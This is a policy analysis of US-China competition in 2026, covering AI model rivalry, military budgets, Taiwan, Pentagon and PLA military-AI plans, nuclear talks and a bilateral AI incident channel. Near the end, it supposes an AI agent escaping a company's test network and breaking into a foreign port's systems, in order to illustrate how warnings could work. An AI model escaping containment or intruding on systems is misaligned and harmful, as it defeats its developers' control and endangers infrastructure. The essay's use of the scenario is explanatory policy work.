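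Distillation is one possible explanation, but Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K3 less on cyber tasks, since Z.ai's results improved rapidly once it gave its model more practice. Graylin answers the distillation accusations by saying that American labs also learn from their rivals' outputs, and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. But if Chinese labs do depend heavily on distillation, they will find it hard to overtake the models they copy, and will fall further behind whenever American companies keep their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

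### One race or two

In March 2026, China adopted a Five-Year Plan that runs to 2030. The plan continues AI Plus, a policy that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, research and public services. The policy focuses on adoption and aims for more than 90% of the economy to be using AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2030.

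Kahl thinks such differences make the idea of a single race misleading. The countries compete to build the best models, to control computing power, to get the rest of the world to adopt their technology, and to put AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one of these doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. He expects the United States to stay ahead in advanced models while China sells slightly weaker, cheaper ones around the world and does better at putting AI into machines. He calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

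Kyle Chan, the analyst who told Congress that Chinese labs were short of capital, also says the two countries have different aims. Graylin says the United States is pursuing a superintelligence that would give it permanent dominance, while China is spreading useful AI through its economy. Figures on Chinese industry partly support Graylin's view. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

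But China is still pursuing frontier AI. Its 2017 national plan still aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, and the Communist Party's proposals for the new Five-Year Plan called for "extraordinary measures" to master technologies including advanced chips. A government interested only in applications could buy much of what it needed or use older models.

In his 2026 essay, Smith argues that a lead in models could matter more than all the rest. If the best AI could break into any system that a weaker AI was defending, a country with a large and sustained lead could empty its rival's bank accounts. The rival could not hack back, because the better AI would also protect the attacker, and a nuclear response would be out of proportion. So there would be no equivalent of the nuclear balance, in which each country knows that attacking the other would bring its own destruction.

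Smith recognises that AI could instead help defenders more, by finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. But he leaves out other forms of retaliation, such as China cutting off rare earths if American hackers attacked its banks. Graylin expects any attempt to cripple a rival's infrastructure to bring a devastating response.

The central disagreement is over how long a lead lasts. Graylin thinks any advantage in software is temporary, and the gap of months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 supports him. During those months, defenders used Anthropic's model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

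Smith would have the better argument if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leading lab could then use its best model to build the next one sooner. One sign of this is Huxiu's report that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, has risen from under 1% to 26%. If this speed-up is why the gap widened in the autumn, the gap should keep widening in 2027. With only a few months of results, it is too early to tell this effect from an ordinary run of good American releases.

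Smith's new essay fits poorly with his 2025 claim that the competition was on pause. He now writes that the United States is "still beating China in the AI race" and warns the Trump administration not to waste the lead by driving away Chinese researchers. He also wants the two countries to cooperate against catastrophic risks, but thinks Beijing is more likely to agree if the United States is comfortably ahead.

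### State direction, commercial rivalry and a presidential pause

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee describes Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate state strategy. The State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help Chinese labs survive heavy losses while charging less than American companies. The committees expect foreign customers to become dependent on the models and then have to pay more.

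Graylin sees companies competing with one another to survive. He thinks open release began as a business decision, with Alibaba hoping to sell cloud services and DeepSeek hoping to attract talented researchers. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came from Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan has trained a strong model entirely on Chinese chips.

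The order of events supports Graylin's account of how open release started. DeepSeek published R1's weights seven months before the State Council announced AI Plus, and he says neither government knew much about the company's advances. The committees have better evidence about the later period, when Beijing adopted the approach and paid for part of it. The state can also overrule the companies. Graylin reports that it has pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and the committees say it has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

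American labs compete with one another in much the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google vie for customers, researchers and investors, and each would lose business to the other two if it stopped improving its models. The US government encourages the contest with China, but these companies would have reason to race even without it.

Trump and Xi could therefore agree to pause AI development, and the labs might still continue. Presidents can suspend a tariff by signing an order, because governments collect tariffs. A pause on AI would have to bind every serious lab in both countries, since any company left out could take the others' customers. The United States has only a few such labs, but the president has no general power to stop them from training models, so Congress would probably have to act. Xi would have to restrain many more companies, but he has more power over them. Chinese officials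 already review models before public release and tell companies which foreign chips they may buy.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if companies cooperated. Counting chips and data centres would miss gains like GLM-5.3's, which came from further training of an existing model. Inspectors would also need access to models that labs use only internally.

The American lead makes an agreement to pause harder to reach. If both countries stopped at the same time, China would be accepting second place for as long as the pause lasted. If only the leading American labs stopped, Chinese labs could catch up within a year at their recent pace, and Washington would lose the lead that Smith thinks would persuade Beijing to negotiate.

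## Taiwan, military forces and military AI

Military plans should be a better guide than AI companies' activity to whether Washington and Beijing have postponed their rivalry, because companies have commercial reasons to keep building, while governments decide what their armed forces buy. The guide is imperfect, since both countries' forces also prepare for other enemies.

### How the two governments describe the contest

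The Asia chapter of the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) puts economics first and military deterrence second, but it still calls a favourable balance of conventional forces "an essential component of strategic competition". That wording supports Ryan Hass, who disagrees with Evan Medeiros and thinks the strategy still treats China as a rival.

The White House also kept the goal of clear military superiority, or "overmatch", which it considered the ideal way to deter a war over Taiwan. It promised a military able to stop an attack anywhere along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. According to the White House, Taiwan matters partly for its chips but mostly for its position. The island separates Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia and gives access to the next island chain, farther out in the Pacific.

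The Pentagon, which the administration renamed the Department of War in September 2025, was more conciliatory. Its *2026 National Defense Strategy*, dated 23 January 2026, ranks defending the American homeland first and deterring China second. It states that the goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* reports that American officials had given Chinese counterparts similar assurances in private, but that recent strategies had not included them. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military used almost the same words, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*.

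The 2018 National Defense Strategy made long-term competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern. The new strategy neither calls China a strategic competitor nor mentions Taiwan. CSIS suggests the Pentagon wanted to leave Trump room to negotiate before his trip to Beijing.

The military plans changed less than the language used to describe them. The Pentagon still intends to build "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, so that an attack would fail. Such a defence covers Taiwan whether or not the document mentions it. The department also promised more contact with the Chinese military. If it follows through, that would be one of the costly signals Hass is looking for.

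A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, quoted by CSIS, saw a "significant softening of U.S. rhetoric" but no end to American efforts to contain China. Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy* found that Chinese analysts generally saw that strategy as a real adjustment in American thinking but not a retreat from competition.

China's official statements combine reassurance with fixed military goals. Beijing says it will never seek hegemony or use nuclear weapons first, but it refuses to rule out force against Taiwan. The Communist Party wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to meet a set of modernisation goals by the army's centenary in 2027, complete its modernisation by 2035 and be "world-class" by mid-century. The party repeated the 2027 goal in its proposals for the new Five-Year Plan, published two days before the Busan truce, and did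 not revise the goal afterwards.

### Budgets, ships and missiles

Both countries spent more on their armed forces after the truce. In March 2026 China announced a 7% increase in its defence budget, after increases of 7.2% in each of the previous three years. The official budget leaves out some military spending, and the Pentagon has estimated that China spends 40 to 90% more than it announces.

The Chinese counts of ships, missiles and warheads below come from the Pentagon's annual reports and describe 2024, before the truce.

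| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence budget, 2026 | About $1 trillion | About $277 billion (official) |
| Warships and submarines | About 290 | More than 370 |
| Aircraft carriers | 11 | 3 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | About 400 |
| Land-based missiles of shorter range | Very few | About 3,100 |
| Nuclear warheads in the military stockpile | About 3,700 | Just over 600 |

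American ships are larger on average, and the United States has far more carriers, but it spreads its fleet around the world. China keeps most of its fleet close to home, where a war over Taiwan would be fought. China's shorter-range missiles could hit Taiwan and American bases in Japan, and some could reach Guam. The United States has few equivalents because a treaty with Moscow banned land-based missiles of these ranges until 2019.

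Both governments plan to exceed these numbers. The Pentagon expects China to have nine carriers by 2035. Trump has proposed a defence budget of $1.5 trillion, about 50% larger than the current one. A Stimson Center critique cites that proposal as evidence that the administration's actions don't match the restraint in its defence strategy.

But much of the extra American money would go to missions other than deterring China. The Department of War gives priority to Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, and to border security and operations in the Western Hemisphere. China could still see the shield as a threat, for the same reason that Washington and Moscow limited missile defences in 1972. If Golden Dome works even partly, Beijing will want more warheads to get through it.

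### Nuclear warheads and the Shenzhen talks

The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 nuclear warheads at the end of 2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. That would require adding about 70 a year. China had been adding about 100 a year shortly before, so production seems to have slowed. The apparent slowdown began before the truce, so the truce can't have caused it. Meanwhile, China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields in its northern deserts.

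On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in Shenzhen. They agreed to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had declared in 1985. The joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Its other main points concerned United Nations reform, petroleum production and the International Criminal Court.

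Two days before the meeting, Höller's *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (2026) reported that Trump's push for reductions had surprised many observers. Trump acknowledged the obstacle, telling Fox News that when the United States asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. On the flight home he told Reuters it was hard for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we’ll give up half", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026).

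The United States and China are stuck because of how their arsenals compare with each other and with Russia's. An American arsenal of 2,000 warheads would still be about three times the size of China's, so Beijing can call its request modest. But Russia has more than 4,000 warheads, so the United States would have fewer than half as many as Russia if it made the cut alone. The last US treaty limiting Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

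Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. The Arms Control Association noted the omission, which could signal flexibility. Trump's story about the 2,000 weapons suggests that Chinese officials still make the same demand in private.

The dialogue could easily stall. American and Chinese officials last held formal nuclear talks in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 they met quietly at international gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Before the Shenzhen meeting, few people expected breakthroughs, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A promise to talk could also be part of a détente like that of the 1970s.

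### Spent missiles and missing generals

Each country has become less ready for a major war in one respect, the United States because it has used up munitions and China because it has removed commanders.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has consumed interceptors and long-range missiles that American forces would also need in the Pacific. In the earlier 12-day war of June 2025, the United States fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude. According to press estimates, that was about a quarter of its stock. At the production rate of the time, 96 a year, replacing 150 interceptors would take more than a year and a half. The 2026 war has gone on for much longer, but the Pentagon doesn't publish its stocks, so outsiders can only estimate how far they have fallen.

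In January 2026, before the war, the Pentagon reached agreements with Lockheed Martin to raise production over seven years to 400 THAAD interceptors a year and 2,000 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, up from about 600. The United States has good reason to avoid a crisis with China while it waits for those deliveries, which fits Hass's view that both sides are buying time.

Xi has removed most of China's top military command. In 2022, he appointed six other members to the Central Military Commission, which he chairs and which runs the armed forces. Five of them are gone, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career investigating misconduct and has never commanded troops in the field. Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, came under investigation in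 January 2026. Lim wrote in August that Liu's post was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

An invasion of Taiwan would require China to coordinate ships, aircraft, missiles and landing troops on a scale it has never attempted in war. The purges have removed experienced planners, which makes that harder for the next few years. They could also make a mistake more likely, because fewer people are left who might tell Xi that a plan would fail.

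### Taiwan after the truce

Tension over Taiwan rose within two months of the Busan meeting. On 17 December 2025 the Trump administration announced an arms package for the island worth about $11 billion, the largest up to then. It included 82 mobile rocket launchers, 420 missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, howitzers and attack drones. The missiles could reach targets on the Chinese coast, but mobile launchers are mainly useful against an invading force because they can fire and move before the enemy finds them.

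China sanctioned 20 American defence companies on 26 December. Three days later it began a two-day exercise called Justice Mission 2025, in which its forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports and fired rockets into nearby waters. Taiwan counted 130 Chinese military aircraft in one day. The arms sale was probably only one cause of the exercise. Beijing was also angry with Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who had said in November that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response.

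Neither government let the confrontation spread to trade. The tariff suspensions continued, as did planning for Trump's visit to Beijing. Because both countries kept up military pressure, their economic restraint is easier to explain as a truce limited to trade than as a general pause.

Chinese pressure has not been constant. In late February and early March 2026, Taiwan reported almost no Chinese military flights near the island for about two weeks, before large numbers of aircraft returned. Beijing may have wanted quiet before the summit, or its air force may have been busy with changes in training or command, but the lull was too short to tell which.

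Washington's position is less certain than the arms sale suggests. A 1979 law commits the United States to providing Taiwan with weapons to defend itself. In 1982, Reagan assured Taiwan that he had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales. But in February 2026, Trump told reporters that he was discussing future sales with Xi.

If Trump gave up arms sales to Taiwan in return for Chinese orders of soybeans or aircraft, it would be an American concession rather than a mutual pause, unless China also reduced its military pressure. Taiwan would also lose weapons it needs for its defence. The White House kept the established policy of opposing any unilateral change to the status quo in the Taiwan Strait, but a president can weaken that policy considerably by delaying weapons.

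American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. The Pentagon had reported three months earlier that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. The two statements are compatible because China can seek that ability without planning to use it in 2027. But if its military reaches the goal, Chinese leaders will have an option they did not have before, and they can change their intentions faster than the United States can build missiles.

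Published forecasts about Taiwan vary with the event being forecast. American foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations at the end of 2025 gave about an even chance of a severe crisis over Taiwan during 2026, but such a crisis could fall well short of an invasion. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, only about a quarter of the American specialists thought China could carry out an effective invasion, while about nine in ten thought it could impose a quarantine, using its coastguard to control which ships reached the island. The customs scheme that worries Niall Ferguson is a form of quarantine, and would need far fewer experienced generals than a landing.

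### The Pentagon's plan for military AI

Ships and missiles change slowly, but a military can replace software within weeks, so the Pentagon's AI policy is better evidence of what the administration chose to do after the truce.

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum was one of three on technology issued that day, and Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who must report progress every month. He gave the projects six months to show users a first version.

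| Project | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat against opponents that also use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence about foreign technology into new weapons "in hours not years" |
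| Project Grant | Replacing fixed deterrent postures with changing pressure whose results commanders can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work and administration |

Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. Until now, a weapon or computer system might spend years in trials before troops relied on it. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any internal requirement that Congress has not written into law, and the Department of War lists testing and certification among the obstacles. Commanders whose exercises don't make meaningful use of AI may lose some funding.

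The memorandum explains this hurry by describing military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Misalignment in an office tool might produce a bad report, but in Agent Network, which is meant to help people decide whom to attack, it could kill the wrong people or start a fight that neither government wanted.

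Another clause requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Companies can no longer sell the military a model while forbidding legal uses they consider too dangerous. The effect became clear in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Other suppliers were more willing. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Hegseth had announced at SpaceX that the department would put xAI's model Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

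The public text of the memorandum refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", never to China. This may reflect the same caution as in the defence strategy that followed two weeks later. But no other potential enemy comes close to the United States in AI, so the race is presumably against China.

### What the Chinese military asks for

China publishes no comparable plan, so researchers study what its military tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 9,000 public tenders for AI-related goods and services that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the tenders with keyword searches and a language model, then read many of them by hand.

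The requests for command software stand out. Some PLA units wanted programs to predict unrest and political tensions from news and social media, while others wanted help choosing targets or combining reports from many sensors into one picture. One tender was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues also found many requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. Because these requests are aimed at a particular opponent, they are unusually direct evidence of what the PLA is preparing for.

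Many armies want such software, but the PLA has a special reason. Its leaders do not trust their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think the leaders hope AI will make up for it. Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his own commanders caused both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI.

The PLA's official position is that humans stay in charge of AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's newspaper and found that those giving a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI in general rose somewhat more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. These keyword counts show the position the military wants to present publicly. They don't show how an officer would act with only minutes to decide on a strike recommended by a computer. The same caution applies to whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human control of military AI.

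Later tenders show the PLA adopting China's commercial language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) report that Chinese military experts envision building DeepSeek into the whole chain from sensors to command.

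The requests continued after the truce. In January 2026, China's military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The Pentagon later added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes that tender and others from the November report by two House committees. In one, the military sought DeepSeek for a cyberwarfare training facility, where it would support "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify any real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

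Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). It is much harder for Washington to stop people from saving a chatbot's answers than to restrict chip sales.

Drones are the most visible part of the effort. At a parade in September 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In March 2026, state television demonstrated Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a ground vehicle. CETC, a state defence company that makes military electronics, claimed in September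 that China was moving from small trials to large-scale use of swarms, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). CETC has an interest in making that claim, but it also admitted in its article that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being any use in combat.

China's military can buy drones from the country's large civilian industry or adapt its designs. The PLA has asked for drones made by DJI, the world's leading maker of consumer models. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) argues that data from civilian companies and research institutes are a good guide to the future of Chinese military technology. Such data are probably a better guide to what China could build than to what the PLA has learned to use.

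### What a tender can prove

A tender is good evidence that a military unit wanted something, but not that a company supplied it, that it worked or that soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to measure adoption. Many of the projects were small and had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, some of which the PLA probably expected to fail.

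The sample also excludes classified documents, which probably describe the most important systems, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They left most drones and other autonomous vehicles for later studies. They did not count tenders by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Their work can therefore show that the PLA is interested in a wide range of uses, but not how those uses rank or how the PLA compares with the American military.

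McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of tenders for advanced American AI hardware, contrary to the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the Chinese military could not rely on it. One laboratory wanted 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is enough to run an existing model but far too few to train one like DeepSeek's. Export controls are unlikely to stop a determined army from getting 16 chips. They could do more by slowing the civilian companies whose models the PLA adopts, which is the stronger part of McFaul and Bresnick's argument.

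The main difficulty in judging whether there has been a pause is the timing of the evidence. The 9,000 tenders all date from before 2025, so they show that the PLA was preparing to fight the United States before the calm began, but not whether it has slowed down since. The request for command servers in January 2026 shows that some buying continued, but one request is too little to tell whether buying increased or decreased.

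### Slow programmes or no pause

Supporters of the pause argument can fairly reply that military programmes would continue during a pause. Shipyards have contracts and trained workers, and a government would not scrap a half-built carrier because of a successful summit. China had begun building its new missile silos by 2021. Its military budget grew by 7%, close to the rate of earlier years, so the pace of its buildup changed little.

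This argument explains the carriers and silos well, but not the choices that both governments made after October 2025. The United States approved a record arms sale to Taiwan, arranged a large expansion of missile production and told its forces to treat AI as a race. China rehearsed a blockade. No old contract forced these actions, and either government could have postponed its own actions without losing much if it had wanted to pause the rivalry.

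Some of the American decisions can be explained without China. Interceptors are useful against Iran, and Trump wants a missile shield whatever China does. The arms sale and the denial defence are harder to explain that way, because both are meant to stop a Chinese attack. The military evidence therefore counts against a postponed rivalry, and the evidence on build-up does so most clearly. The Pentagon's language has changed, but so far this has not led to any known cut in forces meant for the Pacific.

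Orders for software, drones and ammunition offer the quickest further test of the argument that only old programmes are continuing, because governments can reduce them within a year, long before a pause would affect the number of ships. The argument would become much more convincing if researchers found far fewer Chinese tenders for tracking American ships in 2026 than in 2024, or if Congress cut the money for Hegseth's seven projects.

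## US-China talks on AI risk in 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 to hold talks on the dangers of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, while their militaries and companies competed over the technology. What the two governments promised, and whether both put it in writing, matters more than the fact that they agreed to talk, because talks alone would be consistent with either a détente or a pause.

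### From Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments never scheduled a second round after Trump returned to office.

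Anthropic's Mythos model gave both governments a reason to try again. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese officials at first suspected its hacking abilities were American hype, or a pretext for denying it to China. They later worried that American companies could build such tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model".

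Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said its purpose was to agree on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue, but mentioned only promoting AI's development and improving its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). As the Fudan paper points out, Bessent's emphasis on criminals and terrorists steered the talks away from what the two states might do to each other.

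By July, officials were preparing for talks before Xi's September visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the talks to start with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Meanwhile, the Trump administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, and was considering restrictions on American companies that used Chinese models.

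Bessent proposed the incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Xinhua's report of the meeting, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had only one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

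The two leaders approved the channel within a week. The table compares the White House's account, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese release summarised in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue |
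| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Vocabulary | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; the release uses "AI" |

The Chinese release also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported that both governments wanted faster work on military crisis communications, but cited only China for the memorandum. The memorandum could be more useful than the AI dialogue, because any AI incident serious enough to risk a war would quickly involve the armed forces.

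In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit, that the dialogue would let the two governments compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also stressed human judgement. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority among the subjects for discussion.

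After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation that would suppress super intelligence. Guardrails consistent with both statements would have to impose very little on American companies.

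It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a date for it. The Korea Times took the White House's wording to refer to the summit itself. If that is right, the "next exchange" may have been part of the leaders' conversation.

### Bessent's claim about human control

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

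In the interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that would have very different effects. He first said humans must take part in "any" military decision made with AI, which would prevent a drone from picking its own target. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would leave it free to act alone in smaller ones. Finally, he said no major operation should be launched without human involvement. A general could meet that condition by approving an attack and letting AI choose every target afterwards.

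"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
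| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | Any military decision made with AI, or only major operations |
| Role of humans | To keep control | To be "involved" |
| Public evidence | Written accounts from both governments | Bessent's interview |
| Means of checking | None announced | None announced |

The 2024 statement was easy to make because neither country was known to want a computer to decide on nuclear war. It also left out the ways AI could influence that decision, such as by falsely warning a president of incoming missiles. But the decision it covers is clear, and each government can quote the other's words. American officials have no Chinese text to cite if a Chinese general denies that the Shenzhen agreement exists.

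Bessent may have presented a general Chinese principle as a military promise. China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi had made a similar point in Washington in September. That principle could cover chatbots as well as missiles. Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to interpret it in the most impressive way.

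Bessent could also be accurately reporting something the leaders said in private. The Chinese military's official position already gives human commanders the final say, so Xi would have given up little by agreeing. The Pentagon would give up more under a broad promise, considering its Agent Network project and its quarrel with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. Because Bessent runs the Treasury, his account would be more credible if the Pentagon issued matching orders.

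*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by the end of November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement therefore falls short of the joint promise on AI agents and critical infrastructure that Ryan Hass suggested as a costly signal, and a cyberattack on a power grid might not count as a "major military operation".

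### How an incident channel could work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes from the test network and breaks into a Chinese port's computers. The port's engineers see an attack coming from American servers and can't tell whether it is an accident or the first move in a war. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, distrust between the major powers makes this kind of misreading easy.

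With a working channel, the company would tell the US government what had happened, and officials would decide whether it was serious enough to report. If it was, a duty officer in Washington would send Beijing a message explaining when the agent escaped, which systems it had entered and what the company was doing to stop it. A Chinese officer would confirm receipt and pass the message to the port and, if necessary, to the military. Technical staff could then exchange details, such as the internet addresses the agent was using, so the port could block it.

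China would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a deliberate attacker could also claim that an attack was an accident. Details that the port could check would help. If the Americans said they would shut the agent down at noon and the intrusion stopped then, their explanation would be more believable, though not proven, because a deliberate attacker could do the same.

The two governments first need to agree on what to report. The American proposal in September covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November Bessent described warnings about serious incidents involving a government's own models. These descriptions overlap only partly. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack American hospitals, the attack would threaten the United States and involve a Chinese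 model, but Beijing might not know about it. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the dialogue has to settle.

A low threshold for warnings would produce so many messages that officials might overlook an important one, while a high threshold could delay a warning until it was too late. The governments could reduce this problem by naming a few cases that always require a warning, such as an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and enters foreign infrastructure. They could leave other cases to the sender's judgement.

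The channel also needs people who can answer at any hour and have the authority to act. Bessent has led the American side, and He Lifeng, his counterpart in New York, is China's chief trade negotiator. Neither is an obvious person to call about an intrusion in the middle of the night. Experience with military phone lines is also discouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

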